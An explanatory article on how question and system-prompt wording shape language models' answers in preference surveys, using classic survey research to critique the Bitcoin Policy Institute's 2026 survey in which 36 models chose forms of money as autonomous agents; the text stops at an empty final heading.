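# How system-prompt wording steers language models' answers in preference surveys

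## What a preference survey of a language model is, and what counts as framing

A preference survey of a language model asks one or more models to choose between options and reports how often they pick each one. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers use these surveys to look for biases and unsafe values, and some hope to use models as cheap stand-ins for human respondents. Advocacy groups also run them. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's widely reported *Future of Money* (2026), models acting as autonomous agents mostly chose Bitcoin, a digital currency that no state or company issues, for savings.

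As in opinion polls, answers depend on the wording of the question and on what comes before it. Framing is the usual name for this, but the word covers very different changes. A shift in the answers can mean that a respondent is inconsistent, or only that the respondent noticed a new condition in the question.

### The parts of a survey

A survey starts with two pieces of text. The system prompt comes before the user's message and sets the model's role, rules and aims for the conversation. The scenario follows, with a hypothetical situation and a question. A small survey about savings might use "You are a helpful assistant" as its system prompt and this as its scenario:

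> You have $10,000 that you will not need for five years. Would you keep it in a bank deposit, a dollar stablecoin, gold or Bitcoin?

(A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar.)

The model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one according to the temperature setting. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. At temperature 1 it picks at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. The seed is the number that starts the random process. Another researcher can use the same seed to repeat the picks, if the company hosting the model supports this.

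A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, so researchers ask each question many times. They also shuffle the options, because models often favour whichever comes first or last. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 models at temperature 1.0 with the two options in random order, and still had to correct statistically for large position biases in several of them. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave each model 200 pairs of names, numbers or invented cities, in both orders and in 50 wordings, which makes 20,000 comparisons per model for each kind of item.

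The available answers also affect what a survey measures. A typical forced-choice prompt, from *Incoherent Values?* (2026), describes two states of the world and ends with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". These responses are easy to count, but the model cannot express indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and added the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of responses were one of these two, and a forced choice would have recorded all of them as preferences.

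Free text avoids this, and *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that open questions also keep respondents from drifting towards the researcher's own categories. The answers still have to be categorised, usually by a second language model called a judge model. Mahajan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. Some answers are hard to categorise, such as "Half in a bank deposit, the rest in Bitcoin". Researchers also disagree about how the answer format affects the results. According to the review in *GYROval* (2026), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers drifted towards randomness after correction for order and label effects, Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural patterns when the closed options were removed, and Moore and colleagues found the two formats fairly consistent.

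The last step is to tally the answers, and different patterns of answers can produce the same percentage. If Bitcoin gets 60% across ten models, every model may pick it six times in ten, or six models may always pick it and four may never pick it.

### Stated and observed choice

Everything so far concerns stated choice, which is what a model says it would choose in a hypothetical case. Observed choice is what a model does when its action has a real effect, such as spending money. Economists have long made this distinction for people, calling the two stated and revealed preference, because people often choose differently from how they say they would.

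Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, carried the distinction over to language models. They compared the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in concrete cases, for example whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable and then what it would do at the controls of a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley is hypothetical too, so the comparison is between two stated preferences, one of them more vivid. In their own experiments the model picks one of two tasks and then has to carry it out. (For long tasks the researchers cut the output off after 300 tokens to save money, but the model had no way of knowing that when it chose.)

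The objection seems right, and it applies to choices about money. However much detail a scenario gives about an agent's wallet, the answer is only a stated choice unless funds in the wallet actually move. Researchers use the terms loosely, though, and Mahajan and colleagues call answers to written moral dilemmas "revealed".

### Framing in surveys of people

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told students that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that with the first programme "200 people will be saved", while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first, sure option. Another group of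 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. With the first, "400 people will die", while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option, although the outcomes were the same in both versions.

Pollsters had found the problem forty years earlier. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment that split a sample of Americans at random. Half were asked whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a similar gap in the 1970s for a speech by a Communist, which 44 to 48% would not allow and about 22% would forbid. The effect has held up well. *Lack of replication or generalization?*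 (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) counts 36 replications of Rugg's result in ten countries. But the effect isn't universal, and in a 1989 American survey 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it.

Frankovic suggests that "forbid" and "not allow" may differ in meaning, because "forbid" is a strong negative and "allow" may hint at approval. If so, some respondents were answering slightly different questions. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, built on this kind of concern to distinguish two framing effects. An equivalency framing effect occurs when logically equivalent wordings, such as "95% employment" and "5% unemployment", produce different preferences. An emphasis framing effect occurs when a speaker emphasizes some relevant considerations and people then give those more weight, as when one news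 report treats a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety. Scholars of political communication still use the distinction, and Brugman (2025) wrote an encyclopedia entry on it, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*.

Druckman also separates frames in communication, the words a speaker uses, from frames in thought, the listener's understanding of the situation. Tversky and Kahneman's "decision frame" was a frame in thought. With models, it is more practical to start from the words. A frame in this sense is the role, purpose, criteria and emphasis used to present a choice question to the model, and researchers can change it while holding the model, the options and the sampling fixed.

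### Four kinds of wording change

Two kinds are not enough for surveys of language models, because a system prompt can tell the respondent who it is, which a pollster cannot do to a person, and a scenario can contain conditions that rule options out. Each change needs little text, as the savings question shows.

| Kind of change | The savings question, altered |
|---|---|
| Equivalent rewording | "You are putting $10,000 aside for five years. Which would you hold it in: a bank deposit, a dollar stablecoin, gold or Bitcoin?" |
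| Emphasis wording | The original question, plus: "Think about inflation, and about who could freeze the money." |
| Role wording | The original question, under the system prompt: "You are an autonomous software agent that manages its own funds." |
| Constraint wording | The original question, plus: "No company or government may be able to freeze the money." |

Suppose a model picks the bank deposit in the original version and Bitcoin in an altered one. What follows depends entirely on the row.

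A model is inconsistent if it switches its answer when the question is reworded but the facts, the options and the goal stay the same. A respondent with a settled preference should give the same answer to both wordings, apart from random variation in sampling. The simplest checks change only the labels or order of the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports such checks for 30 models choosing between a short-term and a long-term option. For horizons of one to five years, several model families often reversed their choice when the two options swapped places, which makes it hard to call those choices preferences about time.

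It can be uncertain whether two wordings are equivalent. Blumer and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. For every feature they examined, the results differed between wordings by more than chance would explain. One version asked which name the model "would put first", and the model overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet. That is a sensible answer to a question about sorting, so this paraphrase had changed the question. But a change in meaning does not explain another outlier, "Please identify your preferred option". Druckman gives a similar example of changed meaning in surveys of humans. People support more government help for "poor people" and oppose it for "people on welfare", but the two phrases describe different groups, since many poor people are not on welfare.

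Constraint wording adds a condition that the answer must meet, such as that no third party can freeze the money. A government can order a bank to freeze a deposit, and the issuers of the big dollar stablecoins can freeze tokens, so bank deposits and those stablecoins both fail this condition. A model that now picks Bitcoin may have correctly answered a different question, and its answer is poor evidence about what it would choose without the condition.

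Researchers disagree about whether emphasis effects violate invariance. Druckman argues that they do not, because a substantively different consideration has entered the decision. Others worry that people just follow whatever idea is at the front of their minds, which would leave them open to manipulation. Druckman responds by citing experiments by Nelson, Oxley and colleagues in which subjects deliberately weighed how important each consideration was. Survey results on adding the word "freedom" to a question point the same way. Schuman and Presser found that approval rose from 65.8% to 71.7% when they asked whether a person should be "allowed the freedom to speak" against religion instead of "allowed to speak". When Silber and colleagues repeated this with 23,370 people in eleven countries, the effect appeared in the United States and four other countries, and only where freedom is an especially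 prominent value. The word seems to have worked by appealing to something respondents already cared about.

The argument is harder to settle for models. A model has read a great deal about inflation and frozen accounts, so it learns nothing new about money from the added sentence in the table, and a large shift in its answers looks arbitrary. But it does learn that the person asking apparently worries about accounts being frozen, which a good adviser would consider. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate a shift in a model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. Either way, the model's answer was given under certain criteria, and reporting it without them overstates the result.

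Role wording has a similar problem. Trhlik and colleagues regard shifts under an assigned persona as expected, since the model has been told to play somebody else. A model told that it is a cautious pensioner is following that instruction when it chooses the deposit. Roles can also carry unstated constraints: an autonomous software agent may have trouble opening a bank account, and even more trouble storing gold. A survey can't avoid these problems by leaving the role out, because a blank is in effect a role too, as is "helpful assistant".

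Trhlik and colleagues tested something close to this. They kept the model's identity fixed and changed only the task around the question, asking the model to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or giving it no task at all. The questions asked the model to compare two countries, such as which had better vibes or was more democratic. In one model, Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task shifted the choices significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150. With no task, all five models in the study leaned further towards the countries of the Global North than they did on average, so the version without a task was not a neutral midpoint.

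A count of changed answers doesn't show which options they changed to. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* for recording the direction of a prompt's effect as well as its size. In the savings question, the sentence about freezing might move answers towards Bitcoin, which would at least be understandable, or scatter them across all four options, in which case the original answers were probably weak evidence of a preference.

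### Is there a preference to find?

The dispute over emphasis and role rests on an older one about what a preference is. One view is that respondents have stable preferences and the wording of a question obscures them. Another is that respondents construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question supplies. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) defends the second view for people, mainly with evidence from gambles he had studied with Sarah Lichtenstein.

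One pair of bets, offered on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, went as follows. The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average:

(11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9.

Players chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. But when the researchers asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order, a requirement Slovic calls procedure invariance. The disease problem violates a companion requirement, description invariance. Slovic attributes the reversals to the question about price, which he says draws attention to the amounts of money in the bet. When the prizes were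 ones such as film passes and dinners instead of cash, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, with real incentives and a list of thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This could equally mean that people discovered what they had wanted all along or that they learned to be consistent because inconsistency cost them money. In a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic still hold that preferences are constructed.

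Druckman's version of the disease problem suggests that framing affects people less when they can rely on an existing commitment, such as loyalty to a political party. With plain labels, 68% of respondents chose the sure programme in the "saved" wording and 24% in the "die" wording, a gap of 44 percentage points. When the sure programme carried the name of the respondent's own party and the gamble carried that of the opposing party, the figures were 74% and 59%, a gap of 15 points.

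Researchers have defended both views. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Trhlik and colleagues, collected choices over 500 outcomes from 23 models. They found a preference ordering that was more coherent in larger models and persisted when the questions were rephrased and translated into seven languages, and they treat the remaining contradictions as noise. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, likewise found that for flights, restaurants and consumer products, the choice among nine models mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Mahajan and colleagues' results support the other view. They changed only the permitted answers. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation between the values it endorsed and its choices in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions.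 When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a third possibility, that one model holds several orderings and its repeated answers mix them.

If a model has a stable preference, averaging its answers over fifty equivalent wordings should reveal it, but if the question helps to create the preference, the average mostly describes the fifty wordings chosen. The current evidence looks mixed. When Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 50 outcomes, including money, deaths averted and nuclear war, the rankings in different task settings correlated at 0.96 on average, which favours the stable view. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rate at which a model traded money against human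 life varied by a median factor of 1.89.

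## The survey that asked AI models which money they would use

The Bitcoin Policy Institute released its survey on 3 March 2026 under the headline "AI Models Overwhelmingly Prefer Bitcoin and Digital-Native Money Over Traditional Fiat". Fiat money, such as the dollar, is state-issued money that isn't backed by a commodity, and the term also covers bank balances. Luke Danielian, Conner Brown, Ken Egan and David Zell ran the survey. They asked 36 models 28 questions about money and told each model to answer as an autonomous economic agent. Bitcoin was the most common answer overall, and the most common by a very wide margin for savings.

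The Bitcoin Policy Institute calls itself nonpartisan but openly advocates for Bitcoin. Its website describes its work as research and advocacy, and one stated aim is to "support Bitcoin's growth". Its *A Comprehensive Policy Framework for U.S. Leadership on Bitcoin* (2025) covers only Bitcoin, on the grounds that it is distinct from other cryptocurrencies. Its *Strategic Reserve* page features a 2024 report in favour of a national Bitcoin reserve. Citation Needed's *Bitcoin Policy Institute*, an outside profile, places the institute at the centre of a pro-bitcoin advocacy network with its own lobbying arm. Among the survey's authors, Zell founded the institute after directing policy at BTC Inc, a Bitcoin media company, and Brown led Bitcoin and AI policy for Senator Lummis. Egan is a former CIA officer, and Danielian is a computer science student and an intern at the institute.

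The institute's interest in the answer doesn't make the answer wrong. The institute published its prompts and the counts for every model, so anyone can check its conclusions against its data.

### How the survey worked

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology* assigns seven of the 28 scenarios to each of four roles of money: store of value (saving), medium of exchange (paying for things), unit of account (quoting prices and keeping books) and settlement (completing a transfer so that nobody can reverse it). In one savings scenario, the agent has earned 100,000 "units of value" and has to store them for five years. The model names a single instrument and gives its reasons, without a list of options to choose from. The same system prompt precedes every scenario and lists the properties of money that the agent should weigh.

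Each model answered each scenario nine times, with three seeds at each of three temperatures (0.0, 0.3 and 0.7). That makes 252 answers per model and 9,072 in all.

The judge model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the answers into six kinds of money, plus a category for answers with no clear choice. If a model split its funds, the judge counted only the largest part, so a split of 60% Bitcoin and 40% dollars counted as a Bitcoin answer. The published methodology includes no comparison of the judge's labels with human labels.

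The survey's 36 models also included Claude Haiku 4.5, which often broke character or refused to engage with the scenario. Ninety-three of its 252 answers ended up unclassified, almost a third of all the unclassified answers in the survey.

### What the models chose

The institute's results page, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, gives these shares of all answers, in per cent:

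| | Savings | Prices | Payments | Settlement | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 79.1 | 47.0 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 48.3 |
| Stablecoins | 6.7 | 29.5 | 53.2 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| Fiat and bank money | 6.0 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Other cryptocurrencies | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Tokenized assets | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Energy or computing units | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Unclassified | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

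(Tokenized assets are digital tokens that stand for things such as gold or bonds.)

For savings, the models usually cited Bitcoin's fixed supply, its independence from institutions, and the holder's ability to keep the keys without a bank. For payments, they usually preferred stablecoins. The institute describes this as a two-tier monetary system that the models arrived at unprompted, and suggests that it may be optimal for digital economies. The models may instead be repeating what they learned from their training data, since people have written for years about Bitcoin as digital gold and stablecoins as a way to pay. In its list of limitations, the institute itself describes the results as patterns in training data.

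The institute also emphasized 86 answers that proposed pricing goods in units of energy or computing, such as kilowatt-hours or hours of processor time. It says no prompt suggested the idea, although every model was told in the system prompt that it manages its own computational resources. All 86 came from the pricing scenarios, where they made up 3.8% of the answers.

Anthropic's 12 models chose Bitcoin 68.0% of the time on average, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models*, compared with 51.7% for DeepSeek's models, 43.0% for Google's, 39.2% for xAI's, 34.9% for MiniMax's and 25.9% for OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of any single model, 91.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini chose Bitcoin 17.1% of the time, although the press release gives the lowest share as 18.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

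The overall figure of 48.3% therefore depends heavily on which questions and models the survey included. A quarter of the questions were about savings. Across the other three roles, stablecoins received 42.0% of answers and Bitcoin 38.0%. Anthropic made a third of the models, and those models gave 47% of all the Bitcoin answers. The 24 models from other developers chose stablecoins 41.3% of the time and Bitcoin 38.4%. Stablecoins could easily have come first in a survey with a few more questions about payments or slightly fewer Claude models. The savings result depends much less on these choices, and the institute reports that it held for all six developers and all 36 models.

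### The follow-up with newer models

Later in 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute repeated the survey with 13 new models from nine developers. The page is undated, but it was probably released between July and early September, because it calls the new models the "Q3" group and a search engine had indexed a copy by 6 September.

The institute kept the same questions, system prompt and classification method. It again asked each question nine times, but this time left each model at its developer's default sampling settings. This produced 3,276 answers, 819 for each role of money.

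Bitcoin's share of the savings answers fell from 79.1% in the original survey to 70.8%. It was still the leading choice for savings in all 13 models, though its share ranged from 39.7% to 85.7%. Stablecoins rose from 53.2% to 73.5% for payments and from 43.4% to 46.9% for settlement. The big change was in quoting prices, where fiat money rose from 15.7% to 46.9% and replaced Bitcoin, which had led with 47.0%, as the top choice.

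The new data confirm the institute's earlier results for savings and payments but not for prices, and they don't fit well with the March finding that models reject fiat. The institute nonetheless says that the data confirm its earlier results.

It is hard to say why fiat tripled, because the institute replaced all the models at once and also changed the mix of developers. Newer models may choose ordinary money more readily, and the original data contain some hints of this. GPT-5.2 chose fiat in 37.7% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.0%, while its predecessor Sonnet 4.5 never did. The institute noticed the change in the Claude models at the time and attributed it to the whole 4.6 generation. Alternatively, the nine developers in the follow-up may build models with different preferences from those of the original six. Comparing old and new models from the same developer would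 help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Developer or question?

The institute calls the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI "the widest of any variable in the study". It says that the gap exceeds any produced by model size, temperature or scenario type, and infers that training data and alignment methods shape a model's reasoning about money more than its architecture does. (Alignment methods are the techniques developers use to make a model behave as they intend.)

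The gap between the two developers is 42 percentage points. Scenario type made a bigger difference, as Bitcoin's share falls 48 points, from 79.1% for savings to 30.9% for settlement. Anthropic's own models differed even more, from 23.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. Excluding Haiku 4.5, which had many unclassified answers, the range within Anthropic is still 50 points.

Among the variables the institute compared, the best single predictor of a model's answer was what the money was for. The gap between scenarios isn't a sign that the models are inconsistent, since saving for five years and settling a debt today are different tasks, and people also use different money for them.

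The survey can't show whether the inference about training is right. The institute recorded who made each model but not its training data, alignment methods or architecture, which can all differ between developers at the same time.

### Do more capable models prefer Bitcoin?

The institute also reports that "Smarter Models Prefer Bitcoin More". As evidence, it says Bitcoin's share rose with each generation of Claude models, from 41.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 82.1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 89.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.5.

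Anthropic sells Claude in three sizes, with Haiku the smallest and Opus the largest. Here are Bitcoin's shares for all 12 Claude models in the survey, in per cent:

| Generation | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.3 | | |
| 3.5 | 82.1 | 61.5 | |
| 3.7 | | 65.9 | |
| 4 | | 89.7 | 73.0 |
| 4.1 | | | 69.8 |
| 4.5 | 23.8 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| 4.6 | | 52.0 | 76.6 |

The line rises only if one orders the models from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus and stops before generation 4.6. Within each size, the preference for Bitcoin did not rise with every generation. Haiku's rose and then fell sharply. Sonnet's rose until generation 4, dipped slightly and then dropped by more than 36 points. Opus's fell from 91.3% in version 4.5 to 76.6% in version 4.6, the newest of the large models. The preference did not consistently increase with model size either. In generation 3.5 the small model chose Bitcoin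 more often than the medium one, and in generation 4 the medium one chose it more often than the large one.

The results from other developers' models do not support the claim that the preference for Bitcoin rises with capability. The institute ranked all 36 models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several capability tests. The seven non-Anthropic models in the top third together chose Bitcoin 36.8% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the 17 ranked lower. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest score of all 36 models, preferred stablecoins. In its note on that model, the institute described the result as "directly contradicting the idea that smarter models prefer Bitcoin", but it still said in its press release that the preference rose with capability.

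The institute observes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to choose Bitcoin less often. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, chose it 32.1% of the time, while DeepSeek's three chat models chose it between 56% and 60% of the time. MiniMax's models showed a similar pattern. These comparisons involve only a few models that also differ in other ways, so they don't establish that longer reasoning makes a model less likely to choose Bitcoin, but they make it hard to argue that careful thought makes it more likely.

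### Are stablecoins a rejection of fiat?

The institute reported that 91% of answers favoured "digitally-native" money over fiat. It left out the 304 unclassified answers and counted everything except fiat and bank money as digitally native, which gives 7,959 of the remaining 8,768 answers, or 90.8%.

In more than a third of those 7,959 answers, the model chose a stablecoin. The judge's instructions give USDC, USDT and DAI as examples, all of which aim to hold the value of one US dollar. If the dollar loses a tenth of its purchasing power, so does a dollar stablecoin. An agent that picks USDC over a bank deposit is therefore choosing another way to hold and send dollars.

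The models' explanations often included arguments against banks and payment companies, but treated the dollar itself as a given. GPT-5.2 favored USDC because it avoids Bitcoin's price risk and doesn't depend on one bank or its opening hours. Grok 4.1 Fast compared the fees with those of PayPal and international bank transfers. OpenAI's o3-mini chose USDC because its value follows the dollar.

Counting stablecoins together with fiat cuts Bitcoin's lead to about six points. The two categories add up to 3,822 of the 8,768 classified answers, or 43.6%, compared with 49.9% for Bitcoin. Bitcoin's lead comes entirely from savings, where it has 81.0% of the classified answers and the combined group has 13.1%. For prices the two are almost level, with 47.4% for Bitcoin and 45.6% for the combined group. The combined group leads by 59.7% to 36.9% for payments and by 56.7% to 33.5% for settlement. In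 the follow-up, either fiat or stablecoins took first place in every role except savings.

Grouping stablecoins with Bitcoin, as the institute does, is reasonable for someone deciding what payment systems to build for AI agents. Stablecoins also move over public blockchains at any hour, and holding them doesn't require a bank account. The press release notes in brackets that digitally native money includes dollar-pegged stablecoins. But the institute's phrase "overwhelmingly rejected fiat" suggests that the models turned away from state money, when a large share of them chose tokens that track its value.

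A smaller problem is that the judge's instructions treat any mention of gold, stocks or bonds as a tokenized version, on the grounds that an AI agent can't hold physical assets. In one answer, GPT-5 Mini recommended short-term US Treasury bills because the American government backs them. Under these instructions, an answer like that counts as choosing a tokenized asset, and therefore as preferring digital money to fiat. Only 99 answers fell into this category, too few to change the 91% much.

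### From answers to policy

The institute concludes that AI agents "will demand Bitcoin infrastructure", and advises policymakers and financial institutions to prepare for agents whose "revealed preferences strongly favor open, permissionless systems". (Anybody can use a permissionless system without approval.) But the survey recorded only stated choices, and according to the follow-up, the study did not observe agents spending or saving actual money.

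The forecast of demand also conflicts with the institute's own warning, in its methodology, that the preferences of language models "do not predict real-world adoption". That warning seems right, because a company that deploys an agent will normally decide which accounts and wallets the agent can use, whatever the underlying model would choose.

### What the temperature test can show

The institute points to one more result as evidence that the preferences are real. Bitcoin's overall share was 48.1% at one end of the temperature range and 48.7% at the other, a spread of 0.6 percentage points, with 3,024 answers at each setting. The institute says this confirms that the preferences are "embedded in model weights, not artifacts of sampling randomness". (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training.)

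The claim about randomness is fair, because the total did not change much from one setting to another. If it had, the 48.3% would have partly reflected the settings.

Even so, the test is weaker than it looks. Six of the 36 models were reasoning models that don't accept temperature or seed settings. The institute ran them at their defaults but still gave their answers temperature labels, so a sixth of the answers at each labeled temperature came from models whose temperature never changed. Averaging over 36 models could also hide opposite shifts in individual models. And at temperature 0, changing the seed should make almost no difference, so many of the 9,072 answers are nearly identical, which affects any confidence interval.

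The claim about weights doesn't follow. A model's probabilities depend on both its weights and the text it is given, and the survey used the same system prompt for all 9,072 answers. Suppose a model nearly always picks Bitcoin when its system prompt describes an autonomous agent, and nearly always picks a bank deposit when the prompt describes a household's financial adviser. Its answers would barely change with temperature under either prompt, so it would pass the institute's test both times while showing opposite preferences.

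The institute acknowledged in its methodology that the system prompt's framing may influence the results, and promised that future work would "test alternative framings and measure sensitivity". But the follow-up reused the original system prompt, and the experiments that do change the framing have come from outside the institute.

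## How the survey's wording narrows the answers

On its results page, the Bitcoin Policy Institute calls the survey a "blank-slate experiment", but every model received a four-paragraph system prompt before each question, and several of the savings scenarios set conditions that the dollar cannot meet. This text never names Bitcoin, but it gives the model a role, lists the properties that matter in a form of money, and in places rules out some answers.

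### An agent with no owner and no bills

The system prompt, which the Bitcoin Policy Institute published in full, begins by giving the model the role of an autonomous agent "operating independently in a digital economy". In this role, the model manages its own computing resources, deals with other agents and people, and makes its own economic decisions.

This role is unusual because the agent in the prompt has no owner. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds* points out that humans still control AI agents, so a working agent normally has an owner with a bank account, a tax bill and a home currency. The prompt also leaves open whether the agent itself could have a bank account.

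Some models filled that gap themselves. In the quotations that the Bitcoin Policy Institute published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer says that an agent "without legal personhood" faces significant risk with banks, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answer calls frozen accounts a "high probability risk for autonomous AI agents". These answers treat the role as a constraint, favoring Bitcoin partly because they describe banks as unsafe for an AI agent. Banks may be unsafe for AI agents, but that has little to do with how good bank deposits are as money.

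The next clause, also part of the role wording, gives the agent "no inherent loyalty" to any currency, payment system or financial institution. This looks neutral and may stop a model from choosing dollars out of habit, but loyalty is rarely why people save in their national currency. Their wages, rent and taxes are in that currency, so holding it protects them from changes in the exchange rate. The scenarios state the agent's savings in "units of value" and don't say what it will have to pay for later, or in which currency. Someone who owes dollars takes a risk by holding Bitcoin instead, but an agent with no bills in any currency doesn't have that reason to prefer dollars.

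The system prompt ends by banning "disclaimers about being an AI" and asking the model to behave as a genuine economic actor making real decisions. The institute says this ensures genuine engagement, and the ban has a practical justification, since Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke character even with it. The drawback is that a model that would otherwise have explained that it has no money, and no use for any, has to stay in character instead.

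Gizmodo asked some chatbots about the survey. ChatGPT and Claude objected to treating the results as financial preferences, and Claude said the survey measured the reasoning that emerges "when models are framed as economic agents". Grok endorsed the results. These comments are weak evidence, because a journalist's question also frames the answer. But the objection is reasonable, and the ban discouraged models from raising it in the survey.

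### The eight criteria

The institute then tells the model that its decisions are based "purely" on the properties of each instrument, as they relate to its operational needs, and names eight such properties. This is emphasis wording, because every option remains available. But "purely" makes it stronger than usual, because it seems to rule out anything that isn't a property of the instrument, such as an owner's instructions.

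Three of the eight need explaining. Censorship resistance is how hard it is for anybody to block a payment or freeze a balance. Programmability means software can attach rules to the money, for example to release a payment on a certain date. Counterparty risk is the danger that whoever owes you the money fails to pay.

| Criterion | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Unclear, as it could mean a working network, a steady value or legal certainty |
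| Speed | Stablecoins and Bitcoin's Lightning Network (built for fast payments) over bank wires |
| Cost-efficiency | Stablecoins for transfers abroad, with less difference for savings |
| Censorship resistance | Bitcoin over bank money and the big stablecoins |
| Programmability | Stablecoins and ether, and to a lesser extent Bitcoin, over bank money |
| Counterparty risk | Bitcoin and physical gold over bank money and stablecoins |
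| Volatility | Bank money and stablecoins over Bitcoin |
| Long-term value preservation | Disputed, but usually not cash |

The list of criteria disadvantages banks more clearly than it favors Bitcoin. A bank deposit does badly on censorship resistance and programmability, which few people consider when they open a savings account. Volatility counts heavily against Bitcoin, and the institute deserves credit for including it, although its own description of the prompt lists only the other seven criteria. Bank deposits and dollar stablecoins both do better than Bitcoin on volatility, and programmability also suits stablecoins better. The list could therefore help to explain why so few answers chose fiat money, but it does less to explain why Bitcoin beat stablecoins.

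Byron Gilliam made a related criticism in Blockworks' *Will AIs choose bitcoin?*, writing that the researchers "may have led the witness a little" with "crypto-coded terms". He named censorship resistance, programmability and long-term value preservation, which people have spent a decade promoting online as strengths of crypto. The criticism fits the first two terms better than the last, because anyone saving for the long term wants to preserve value, whatever the currency.

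The models' explanations partly support Gilliam. The Bitcoin Policy Institute published one quotation from each of the 36 models. Seven contain the phrase "counterparty risk", and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeats "long-term value preservation" word for word. But eleven mention Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins, and neither the system prompt nor any savings scenario mentions supply. These counts are only illustrative, because the institute picked the quotations. They do suggest that many models, when asked how to preserve value, went beyond the criteria and added an argument about scarcity that they had learned elsewhere.

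The list also leaves out properties that favour ordinary money. Creditors generally have to accept legal tender in payment of a debt, and governments collect taxes in their own currencies. Deposit insurance repays savers up to a limit if their bank fails, which removes much of the counterparty risk from a modest deposit. The agent might also care about earning interest, or about recovering its money after a theft. Nobody can replace the keys to its Bitcoin if it loses them.

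There is some evidence that models' preferences among assets depend on the assets' properties. In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) gave nine models profiles of eight instruments, including dollar cash, gold and Bitcoin, and asked them to rank the instruments by how reliable they are as money. Legal tender status, government backing and a long history were associated with better ranks in all nine models, and high liquidity (ease of selling quickly) in eight. Decentralization and fixed supply were associated with worse ranks in eight of the nine.

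The institute's system prompt names none of the four favourable attributes. We can't conclude that adding them would have reversed the result, because Wu's attributes come in bundles (dollar cash has all four favourable ones) and the data don't isolate the effect of any one attribute. Adding them would also have nudged the models, but towards banks. Any list of criteria favours some answers, which is a good reason to test more than one list.

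### One clear answer

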